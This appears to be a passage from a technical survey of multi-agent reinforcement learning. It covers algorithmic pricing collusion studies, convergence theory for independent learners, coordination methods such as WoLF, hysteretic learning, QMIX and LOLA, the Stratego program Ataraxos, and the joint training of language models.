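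Other critics attribute the high prices to inadequate learning. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by John Asker and colleagues with memoryless Q-learners. Prices were competitive when the learners also received data on what their other prices would have earned, but higher when they received only the result of the price they chose and made faulty inferences from it. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which sufficient exploration eliminated the collusion, and notes that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing.

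Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that high prices can arise without punishment. Suppose that all Q-values start at zero and that, by chance, every firm charges the same high price throughout the exploration phase. The estimate for that price becomes positive while all others remain at zero, so the firms keep charging it and never learn that undercutting pays. Chica and colleagues give an explicit positive lower bound on the probability of this outcome. The same argument works for the competitive price, so chance during exploration can determine whether prices end up high or low.

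In a 2023 reply, Calvano and co-authors distinguished genuine collusion, which relies on punishment, from spurious collusion, in which the programs fail to find a profitable price cut. They classified their 2020 results as genuine because of the price wars and the effect of the discount factor.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) challenged that interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, using 1,024 newly trained pairs of programs. High prices appeared again. After a forced price cut, the other program cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their former pattern in 1,006. But the other program also cut its price after a forced price increase in 960 pairs, a response Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 states eventually led back to the same prices, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues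 had seen the same property in 92 percent of their sessions and interpreted it as a robust return to cooperation.

The strongest evidence comes from solving the induced MDP. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze one program's policy and computed the other's exact best response. Switching to that response raised the other program's profit by 17.5 percent on average, and at least one program could gain by switching in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and that the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2 percent.

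Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe those earlier losses as one-step losses, which probably explains much of the difference. A plan of several price changes can be profitable even if no single change from the usual prices is, because the plan may reach states where the program's learned policy is poor. A policy is a best response only if it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation in every state that a better plan could reach. The training also differed somewhat, with a fixed two million steps and regular restarts.

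Prices also depend on which programs are paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen programs from different runs, a price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites a similar earlier result by Eschenbaum and colleagues. High prices in this simulated market are therefore well established, but the threat of punishment does not appear to sustain them. Learning stopped because exploration had ended, even though profitable deviations remained.

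### Where independent learning does converge

Many convergence results concern policy gradient methods, in which each agent repeatedly changes its own policy in the direction that most increases its own value. Barakat (2025), in *Introduction to Stochastic Games and Multi-Agent RL*, shows that if every policy visits every state, a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent can improve its value to first order by a small change to its own policy. Under this condition, gradient learners can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, though they may not converge at all.

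When two agents with opposed rewards learn at once, they can move away from equilibrium. Let x and y be the differences between the two agents' action probabilities and their equilibrium values, and suppose the first agent earns xy and the second −xy. With step size η, simultaneous gradient steps change x to x + ηy and y to y − ηx. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so the agents spiral outwards. At η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps until a probability reaches 0 or 1.

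Different learning speeds can fix this. Constantinos Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich proved in 2020 that independent policy gradient converges to a minimax equilibrium in two-agent zero-sum Markov games if one agent learns sufficiently more slowly than the other. The fast agent then stays close to a best response, so the slow agent in effect improves its worst-case value. The tracking bound likewise requires one agent to change slowly compared with the other's learning.

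In Markov potential games, agents can learn at the same speed and still converge. These games have a single function Φ of the joint policy, called the potential. When one agent changes its policy, its own value changes by exactly as much as Φ. Each agent's gradient is therefore part of the gradient of Φ, so small simultaneous steps increase Φ. The simplest case is shared rewards, where Φ is the common value. Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved convergence to Nash equilibria for this class in 2022. The guarantee does not rule out poor equilibria, such as (b, b) in the climbing game.

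In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) gave what they believe is the first guarantee that independent learners reach the best joint policy in shared-reward games with random transitions. Their agents estimate values on a faster timescale than they change policies.

The shared machine has no potential Φ. Around its best-response cycle, the agents that switch policies gain 3.65, 2.55, 4.62 and 11.99, about 22.8 in total. If each gain equalled the change in Φ, the total would be zero, because the cycle ends at the joint policy where it began.

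An α-potential game relaxes the definition by letting each agent's gain differ from the change in Φ by up to α (which is unrelated to the step size). *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) bounds the largest gain available from deviating, averaged over T steps of learning, for agents that see only the state and their own actions and costs. If agents hold their policies fixed while collecting data, one part of this average shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). If they update after every step, it shrinks as T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 180 times as many steps instead of 16.

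Other parts of Etesami's bounds don't shrink as T grows. They depend on α, bias in the agents' estimates and how strongly one agent's action affects the transitions. For the shared machine, the four gains in the cycle imply that α is at least 5.7. That error is large compared with the gains themselves, which are between 2.55 and 11.99, so the result is of little use for the machine. It is more useful for problems such as assigning jobs to servers, where many agents share resources and each affects the state only slightly.

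### Why no simple rule works for every game

A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's updates may depend on its own rewards and on everyone's behaviour, but not on the other agents' rewards. Independent learners use uncoupled rules. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

The shared machine illustrates the idea behind the proof. Let q be the probability that the owner repairs and h the probability of hard use, with the equilibrium at q = 53/90 and h = 22/27. A learning rule that always converges must leave these probabilities unchanged at every equilibrium. When h = 22/27, the owner is indifferent, and for any q strictly between 0 and 1, some reward for hard use would make the second user indifferent too. Every such q is therefore part of an equilibrium for some value of that reward. The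 owner's rule does not depend on the second user's rewards, so it must leave every such q unchanged when h = 22/27. Likewise, the second user's rule must leave every h strictly between 0 and 1 unchanged when q = 53/90, because some repair price would make that h part of an equilibrium.

Close to the equilibrium, the changes are therefore approximately

dq/dt = A(h − 22/27),

dh/dt = B(q − 53/90)

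for some constants A and B. Neither agent's own distance from equilibrium pulls it back. A sensible owner repairs less when hard use is more common, so A is negative, and a sensible second user is harder on the machine when repairs are more common, so B is positive. To a first approximation, the two then circle the equilibrium forever. If A and B have the same sign, almost every starting point leads away from it.

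This does not contradict the results for shared and opposed rewards, where an agent's own rewards also determine everyone else's. Random search can also work. Under an uncoupled rule that Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young described in 2006, two agents occasionally try new strategies at random and spend most of their time near an equilibrium. But such searches can be extremely slow. Hart and Yishay Mansour later proved that, in the worst case, the time uncoupled procedures need to reach a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of agents. Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to reach, as the work of Yorulmaz and colleagues on independent learners illustrates.

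### Good results despite the theory

Independent learners have often worked well in applications. Matignon and colleagues list a robot arm, robots that carry objects together and urban traffic control. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe a surface that moves small objects with jets of air. Each of the surface's control units runs ordinary Q-learning and ignores the others, because central control would need too much processing and communication.

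Independent policy gradient methods have also done well on standard tests. In 2020 Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tried independent proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each unit of a team is a separate agent. Independent PPO matched or outperformed leading methods that train the agents jointly. Chao Yu and colleagues later reported strong results for PPO, including an independent version, on several cooperative benchmarks.

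PPO discourages large policy changes in a single update, which keeps ε small in the tracking bound. De Witt and colleagues suggested that robustness to some forms of non-stationarity might explain their results. The agents in these tests also share a reward, so the best-response cycle of the shared machine cannot occur.

Benjamin Ellis and colleagues showed in 2022 that policies given only the current time step, with no observations of the battle, could win a substantial share of games in many StarCraft scenarios. Success in those scenarios is therefore weak evidence that independent learners can adapt to partners whose behaviour changes.

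## Methods that steady the learning target

An independent learner's target moves when the other agents change their policies, because those policies are part of the problem it is solving. Agents can steady the target by freezing or slowing their policies, by learning the effects of joint actions, which never change, or by predicting how the others will learn. They can also accept a guarantee that doesn't need a fixed target. Each remedy takes more time, requires more information or gives a weaker result.

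### Freezing policies for a while

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide learning into long exploration phases. An agent needs to see only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and it need not know that other agents exist. All agents repeat the same steps:

1. Throughout a phase, follow one deterministic policy, but take a random action with a small probability ρ. Run ordinary Q-learning on the results.
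2. At the end of the phase, list the policies whose actions all come within a small tolerance of the best estimate.
3. If the current policy is on the list, keep it. Otherwise keep it anyway with probability λ, the inertia, and switch to a random policy from the list with probability 1 − λ.

Nobody changes policy within a phase, so each agent faces a true MDP and the Q-learning theorem applies again.

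Inertia makes agents less likely to correct the same mistake at the same moment. If neither of the two partners orders a repair, each learns that ordering would help, and without inertia both start ordering. They then pay twice, so both stop, and the cycle repeats forever. With λ = 0.5, there is an even chance at each update that exactly one of them switches, and after that neither wants to change.

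The method works in weakly acyclic games, where from any set of deterministic policies, some sequence of best responses by one agent at a time leads to a deterministic equilibrium. All games with shared rewards are weakly acyclic. Arslan and Yüksel proved that the probability that the agents are at an equilibrium in any late phase can be made as close to 1 as desired by making the phases long enough and ρ and the tolerance small enough.

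They tested this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the state shows, with 70 percent reliability, whether both agents cooperated at the previous step. The agents were at an equilibrium in 26 percent of phases when each phase lasted 10 steps, 93 percent when it lasted 100, and 99 percent when it lasted 1,000.

The shared machine has no deterministic equilibrium, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. More accurate learning only makes the agents follow the best-response cycle more closely. At every point of the cycle exactly one agent wants to switch, so with λ = 0.5 they complete the cycle about once every eight phases.

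Even when the method converges, it may reach a poor equilibrium. Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that in shared-reward games, a bad equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. In their extension, each agent uses its results from a window of recent phases to estimate the best result it could get, which lets the agents leave an equilibrium that falls short.

### Learning at different speeds

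Agents can also learn continuously, one much more slowly than the other, as in the convergence result for two-agent zero-sum games. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) states the standard theorem for such two-timescale methods. The theorem requires that the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one go to zero, and that the fast part have a single resting point for each position of the slow part.

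On the shared machine, this assumption fails at the equilibrium. Suppose the second user learns quickly and the owner slowly. The second user uses the machine hard when the owner repairs with a probability above 53/90, and gently when the probability is below that. The owner repairs less under hard use and more under gentle use, so the repair probability settles near 53/90, its equilibrium value. Because the second user's best response jumps at that value, the second user keeps switching between hard and gentle use. If it changed its probability of hard use smoothly instead, both agents could settle near the equilibrium.

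A single agent can also vary its learning rate. In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, Bowling and Veloso (2001) proposed the "Win or Learn Fast" (WoLF) principle. An agent learns slowly while it earns more than its equilibrium policy would earn against the other agent's current policy, and quickly while it earns less.

The earlier game illustrates why this helps. The first agent earns xy and the second −xy, where x and y are the signed distances of their policies from equilibrium. With tiny gradient steps at a constant rate, the agents circle the equilibrium. The first agent moves x in the direction of y, so x moves away from equilibrium when xy > 0. The agent is also winning then, because its equilibrium policy would earn 0. WoLF therefore slows every outward movement and speeds up every inward one. If the fast rate is twice the slow one, each quarter-circle divides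 the distance from equilibrium by √2, and a full circle reduces it to one fourth.

Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, proved that agents using this rule converge in repeated games with two agents and two actions each. The rule requires each agent to know an equilibrium policy, which usually depends on the other agent's rewards. Their practical version, WoLF policy hill-climbing, compares the agent's current policy with its average policy so far. It converged in several experiments, but Yongacoglu and colleagues note that there are no formal results for it in Markov games.

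### Learning less from bad outcomes

When agents share a reward, an agent may get a bad result because of its partner's action. *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, gives each agent two step sizes, α when the target is above the agent's estimate and a smaller β when it is below.

In the climbing game, the best action, a, has the lowest average payoff when the partner chooses at random. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the first agent's estimates instead drift towards 6.67 for a, 4.76 for b and 4.17 for c, so a ranks first. The table shows the share of 3,000 trials that ended at an optimal joint action.

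| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game, k = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 12.1% | 64% |
| Optimistic Q-learning (β = 0) | 95.8% | 50.6% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Fully optimistic agents fail in the penalty game because they never lower an estimate. Actions a and c both reach an estimated value of 10, and two agents that pick between them at random choose the same action only half the time.

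The method also worked on a task in which two predators had to catch a prey on a grid. It matched a central Q-learner, though each predator's table had 48,510 entries and the central learner's had 242,550.

Hysteretic learning fails when the environment causes the bad outcomes, because it then treats lucky outcomes as evidence of a good action. Suppose the second user is always hard on the machine, so that a run wears it out with probability 0.8. An owner with these step sizes weights each wear event a tenth as much as each survival, and values the machine as if the probability of wear were 2/7. This owner repairs a Worn machine and gets 17.09, although running it is worth 20. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2018) uses hysteretic Q-learning as an example of a general pattern, in which a method that solves one coordination problem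 remains vulnerable to others.

Lenient learners reduce this bias by ignoring low rewards often at first and less as they gain experience with an action, so their estimates eventually become ordinary averages. If they stop ignoring low rewards before their partners have coordinated, the partners' mistakes again lower the estimates of good actions. According to Yongacoglu and colleagues, hysteretic and lenient methods have only empirical support. The optimistic method has a proof, but only for shared-reward games without randomness.

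### Critics that see every action

If designers train all the agents together, they can use information that the agents won't have later. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced a well-known version, MADDPG, in 2017. Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions from the agent's own observations, and a critic, which estimates Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) from the state and everyone's actions. The critic's target is

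rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s', a₁', …, aₙ'),

where the actors' slowly changing copies supply the next actions. After training, the designers discard the critics.

The probabilities P(s'|s,a) for a joint action a do not depend on the policies that chose it, so old data remain valid for estimating them. This helps the owner, who was slow to notice a switch to hard use because the replay buffer was full of gentle use. An owner who also records the kind of use can estimate the wear probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 separately, and both estimates stay correct after the switch. The owner then only has to update the estimate of how often each use occurs, and recent runs provide enough data for that.

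The target still depends on the other agents' current policies, so it changes as they learn, and MADDPG has no general convergence guarantee. In a test by Lowe and colleagues, one agent had to tell another which landmark to visit. The listener reached the right landmark in 84 percent of episodes with MADDPG, and in 32 percent when each agent trained its own critic.

A central critic does not always help. Xueguang Lyu and colleagues proved in 2021 that converged central and individual critics give the same expected policy update when training uses fresh data, but that the central critic's updates are noisier. Any advantage of a central critic must therefore come from its being easier to learn.

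### Value factorisation

With a shared reward, value factorisation avoids a separate table entry for every joint action. It builds the joint value Q(s,a) from one function Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) per agent. For the agents to act separately, the individual maxima must together form the joint maximum:

(argmax Q₁, …, argmax Qₙ) = argmax Q.

Kyunghwan Son and colleagues named this the individual-global-max condition in 2019. It also reduces the computation needed for training. With 20 users and two actions each, finding the maximum in the Bellman target takes 40 evaluations instead of about a million.

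Value decomposition networks (VDN), from Peter Sunehag and colleagues in 2017, satisfy the condition by adding the individual values. QMIX, from Tabish Rashid and colleagues in 2018, combines them with a neural network whose output never falls when an individual value rises. Both train the combined value on the shared reward, so neither needs a separate reward for each agent.

The two partners show what a sum cannot express. These are the true joint action values for a Worn machine at γ = 0.9:

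| | Second partner orders | Second partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| First partner orders | 22.86 | 25.86 |
| First partner does not | 25.86 | 25.28 |

If Q were Q₁ + Q₂, the two diagonals would have the same total, because each contains every individual value once. Here the totals are 48.14 and 51.72. The closest sum, by least squares with equal weights, is

| | Second partner orders | Second partner does not |
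|---|---|---|
| First partner orders | 23.76 | 24.97 |
| First partner does not | 24.97 | 26.17 |

According to this table nobody should order, so the machine stays Worn forever and is worth 20 instead of 25.86.

QMIX cannot represent the true table either. It must rank an agent's actions the same way whatever the others do, but ordering raises the joint value if the partner does not order and lowers it if the partner does. Its closest fit gives 25.67 to every combination except the one in which both order, so neither agent ordering gets the same value as one agent ordering, even though one of them has to order. QMIX improves on VDN for a task that gives a reward of 10 if both agents take part and 0 otherwise. VDN cannot represent that table because its diagonals have unequal sums, but QMIX can because taking part never lowers the value.

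Later methods such as QPLEX can represent any joint values that satisfy the condition, but a richer function is harder to train. Fitting a restricted function to Bellman targets can still stop the update from being a contraction, as in the two-state example of divergence.

### Scores on cooperative benchmarks

For years, researchers compared these methods on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Chao Yu and colleagues found that PPO with a central critic won 88 percent of games in a hard scenario with six units against eight, while QMIX won 9 percent. Jian Hu and colleagues then reported very high win rates for QMIX after minor tuning, so such gaps depended partly on how well each team had set up its rivals' algorithms.

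Newer tests cover more tasks. George Papadopoulos and colleagues found in 2025 that several methods with leading scores on StarCraft and simulated football could do worse than standard ones on other cooperative tasks. In the same year, Omayma Mahjoub and colleagues reported that their method, Sable, beat earlier methods on 34 of 45 tasks in six environments and could handle more than a thousand agents. Sable's agents choose in sequence, each taking the earlier choices into account. This would solve the partners' problem, because the second partner would know whether the first had ordered. However, the agents must stay connected after training.

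Hanabi is a card game in which players share a score and each player sees every hand but their own. The system in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) set new records for every number of players from two to five. Its two-player version needed about a hundredth of the computing power of its predecessor.

### Predicting how the others will learn

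An agent could also treat the others' policies as part of the state. If their learning rules are fixed, the pair (s, π₋ᵢ) has the Markov property, and the agent faces an MDP again. But the new state space is continuous, and the agent must observe or estimate the others' policies and know how they learn. If the others model the agent in the same way, their learning rules are no longer fixed.

Opponent modelling usually estimates only the others' current policies, as the joint-action learners of Claus and Boutilier did. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017, each agent also assumes that the other is about to take a gradient step, and accounts for the effect of its own policy on that step.

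In the game with payoffs xy and −xy, the second agent's next step of size η will change y by −ηx. Raising x by one unit therefore lowers y by a further η, and each unit of y adds x to the first agent's payoff. This makes the LOLA gradient for x equal to y − ηx instead of y. By the same reasoning, the gradient for y is −x − ηy. The extra terms pull both agents towards equilibrium. With η = 0.1, LOLA learners halve their distance from equilibrium about every 140 steps, while ordinary learners double theirs in the same number of steps.

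In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per step, while ordinary gradient learners averaged −1.98. Most LOLA agents had learned to cooperate and to answer defection with defection.

LOLA requires second derivatives and the other agent's rewards, or an estimate of them. It can also move away from a Nash equilibrium. At the equilibrium of the shared machine, hard use harms the owner, and repairing less would make hard use less attractive. A LOLA owner would therefore lower the probability of repair below 53/90. Alistair Letcher and colleagues showed in 2018 that two LOLA agents can fail to converge even in simple games, because each wrongly assumes the other will yield.

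### Settling for low regret

V-learning, which Chi Jin and colleagues analysed in 2021, uses learning rules that keep an agent's average regret close to zero after many choices, instead of searching for a fixed point. Regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all the agent's past choices and what the agent actually earned. The guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the rewards, so it holds however much the other agents change.

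V-learning is for episodes of H steps. At each state and step, an agent keeps one number, V(s), and a separate copy of such a learning rule. After a visit it updates

V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r + V'(s') + bonus],

where V' is its estimate for the next step and the bonus encourages exploration. It then reports r + V'(s') to the learning rule as the payoff of the action it took. There is no maximum in the update and no table of joint actions.

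The result is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. To play it, the agents use shared random numbers to pick the same earlier visit to the current state, and each follows the policy that it had then. The number of episodes needed is of order

H⁵SA/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. Unlike the number of joint actions, A does not grow with the number of agents.

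The guarantee applies to the mixture of past policies, but the agents' latest policies may still cycle, as on the shared machine. With two agents and opposed rewards, the mixture yields approximate minimax policies. *Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2021) applies the method to shared rewards, with each agent learning on its own. In its stage-based version, an agent collects data for a whole stage before changing a value, which is a milder form of the frozen phase.

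### Hidden information

So far, we have assumed that all agents see the state. In a decentralised partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), the agents share a reward, but each receives only private observations. Each agent's policy must map its own history to an action, and the value of that action depends on what its teammates would do after histories it cannot see. An agent can therefore write a Bellman equation in terms of its own history alone only if the other agents' policies are fixed.

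Garrido-Merchán describes an exact reduction that gives a planner an MDP whose states are called occupancy states. The planner's action is a set of rules that specifies what each agent will do at the next step for every possible history. This MDP is deterministic because the planner can compute the next occupancy state from the rules without seeing what happens. However, the number of possible rule sets is enormous. With two possible observations per step, an agent has 32 observation histories after five steps, and with two actions it has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets of rules for the next step.

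When agents have opposed rewards, bluffing adds another difficulty. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that, according to the researchers, each bluff is worth less the more often a player bluffs. The value of a move therefore depends on how the player would have moved with other pieces.

### Self-play in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego-playing program called Ataraxos, and *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026.

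Ataraxos learns by playing against itself, so its opponent changes whenever it does. To steady the process, training penalises the policy for moving away from a fixed, largely random one, and also for changing too much in one update. The penalty and the update size start large and shrink together.

The game with payoffs xy and −xy shows why they have to shrink together. Suppose a penalty of strength τ pulls both policies towards equilibrium, so that the gradients become y − τx and −x − τy. A step of size η then multiplies the distance from equilibrium by

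√((1 − ητ)² + η²),

which is below 1 only if η < 2τ/(1 + τ²), or roughly 2τ when τ is small. With τ = 0.1, steps of 0.1 converge. With τ = 0.01 they spiral outwards, and the step size must fall below about 0.02. In a real game the penalty pulls towards a policy that is not an equilibrium, so it has to fade for the final policy to be good. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing it too slowly left the program weak, and that reducing it too fast made play too predictable and often easy to exploit.

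During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples possible arrangements, simulates each candidate move using its own policy for both players, and uses the results to make one more update of the same kind, at the current position only.

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. Its policy stayed fixed, and Niemeijer could study its play over three weeks. These 20 games are still a weaker test of exploitability than Littman's soccer experiments, which used specially trained challengers. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship. Training the main networks took one week on 16 processors, and the total training cost was a few thousand dollars. The main run used about 1/500 as much computing as DeepMind's earlier Stratego program. Programs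 with the same design also beat top human players at a faster version of Stratego and the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game with two players against one.

### Training language models together

Most methods that train several language models as a team use shared rewards and fresh data from the current models, so the data never includes earlier versions of a partner. Shuo Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat two models that write or program together as a Dec-POMDP. They train both models on a common score for the joint result, and each model later works from its own prompt. This is a simple form of centralised training, without a learned critic.

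Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training single models, samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a team, a model's prompt contains what its partners wrote, so answers from different runs no longer respond to the same prompt. In *Stronger-MAS*, Yujie Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore sample several answers from one agent at one turn, holding fixed everything the partners have written so far. On long planning tasks, models trained this way reached 96 to 99.5 percent accuracy, compared with 14 to 47 percent for a single model trained by reinforcement learning. Gains in programming were much smaller, averaging about 4 to 8 percent.

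In *MAPoRL*, Chanwoo Park and colleagues (2025) trained models to discuss a problem over several turns, and a verifier scored their answers. Training the models together improved results, including on kinds of problems absent from training, but training one model alone did not produce effective collaboration.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues trained a language model by having it play both sides of simple zero-sum games. The two sides of a game can have different expected scores, so the method compares each result with a running average for the same game and role. This removes a source of noise but does not stop the opponent from changing. After training only on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 8.6 percent on mathematics tests and 8.4 percent on general reasoning tests. These scores measure how well the skills transfer, and give little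 evidence of whether the model's poker policy is close to an equilibrium.
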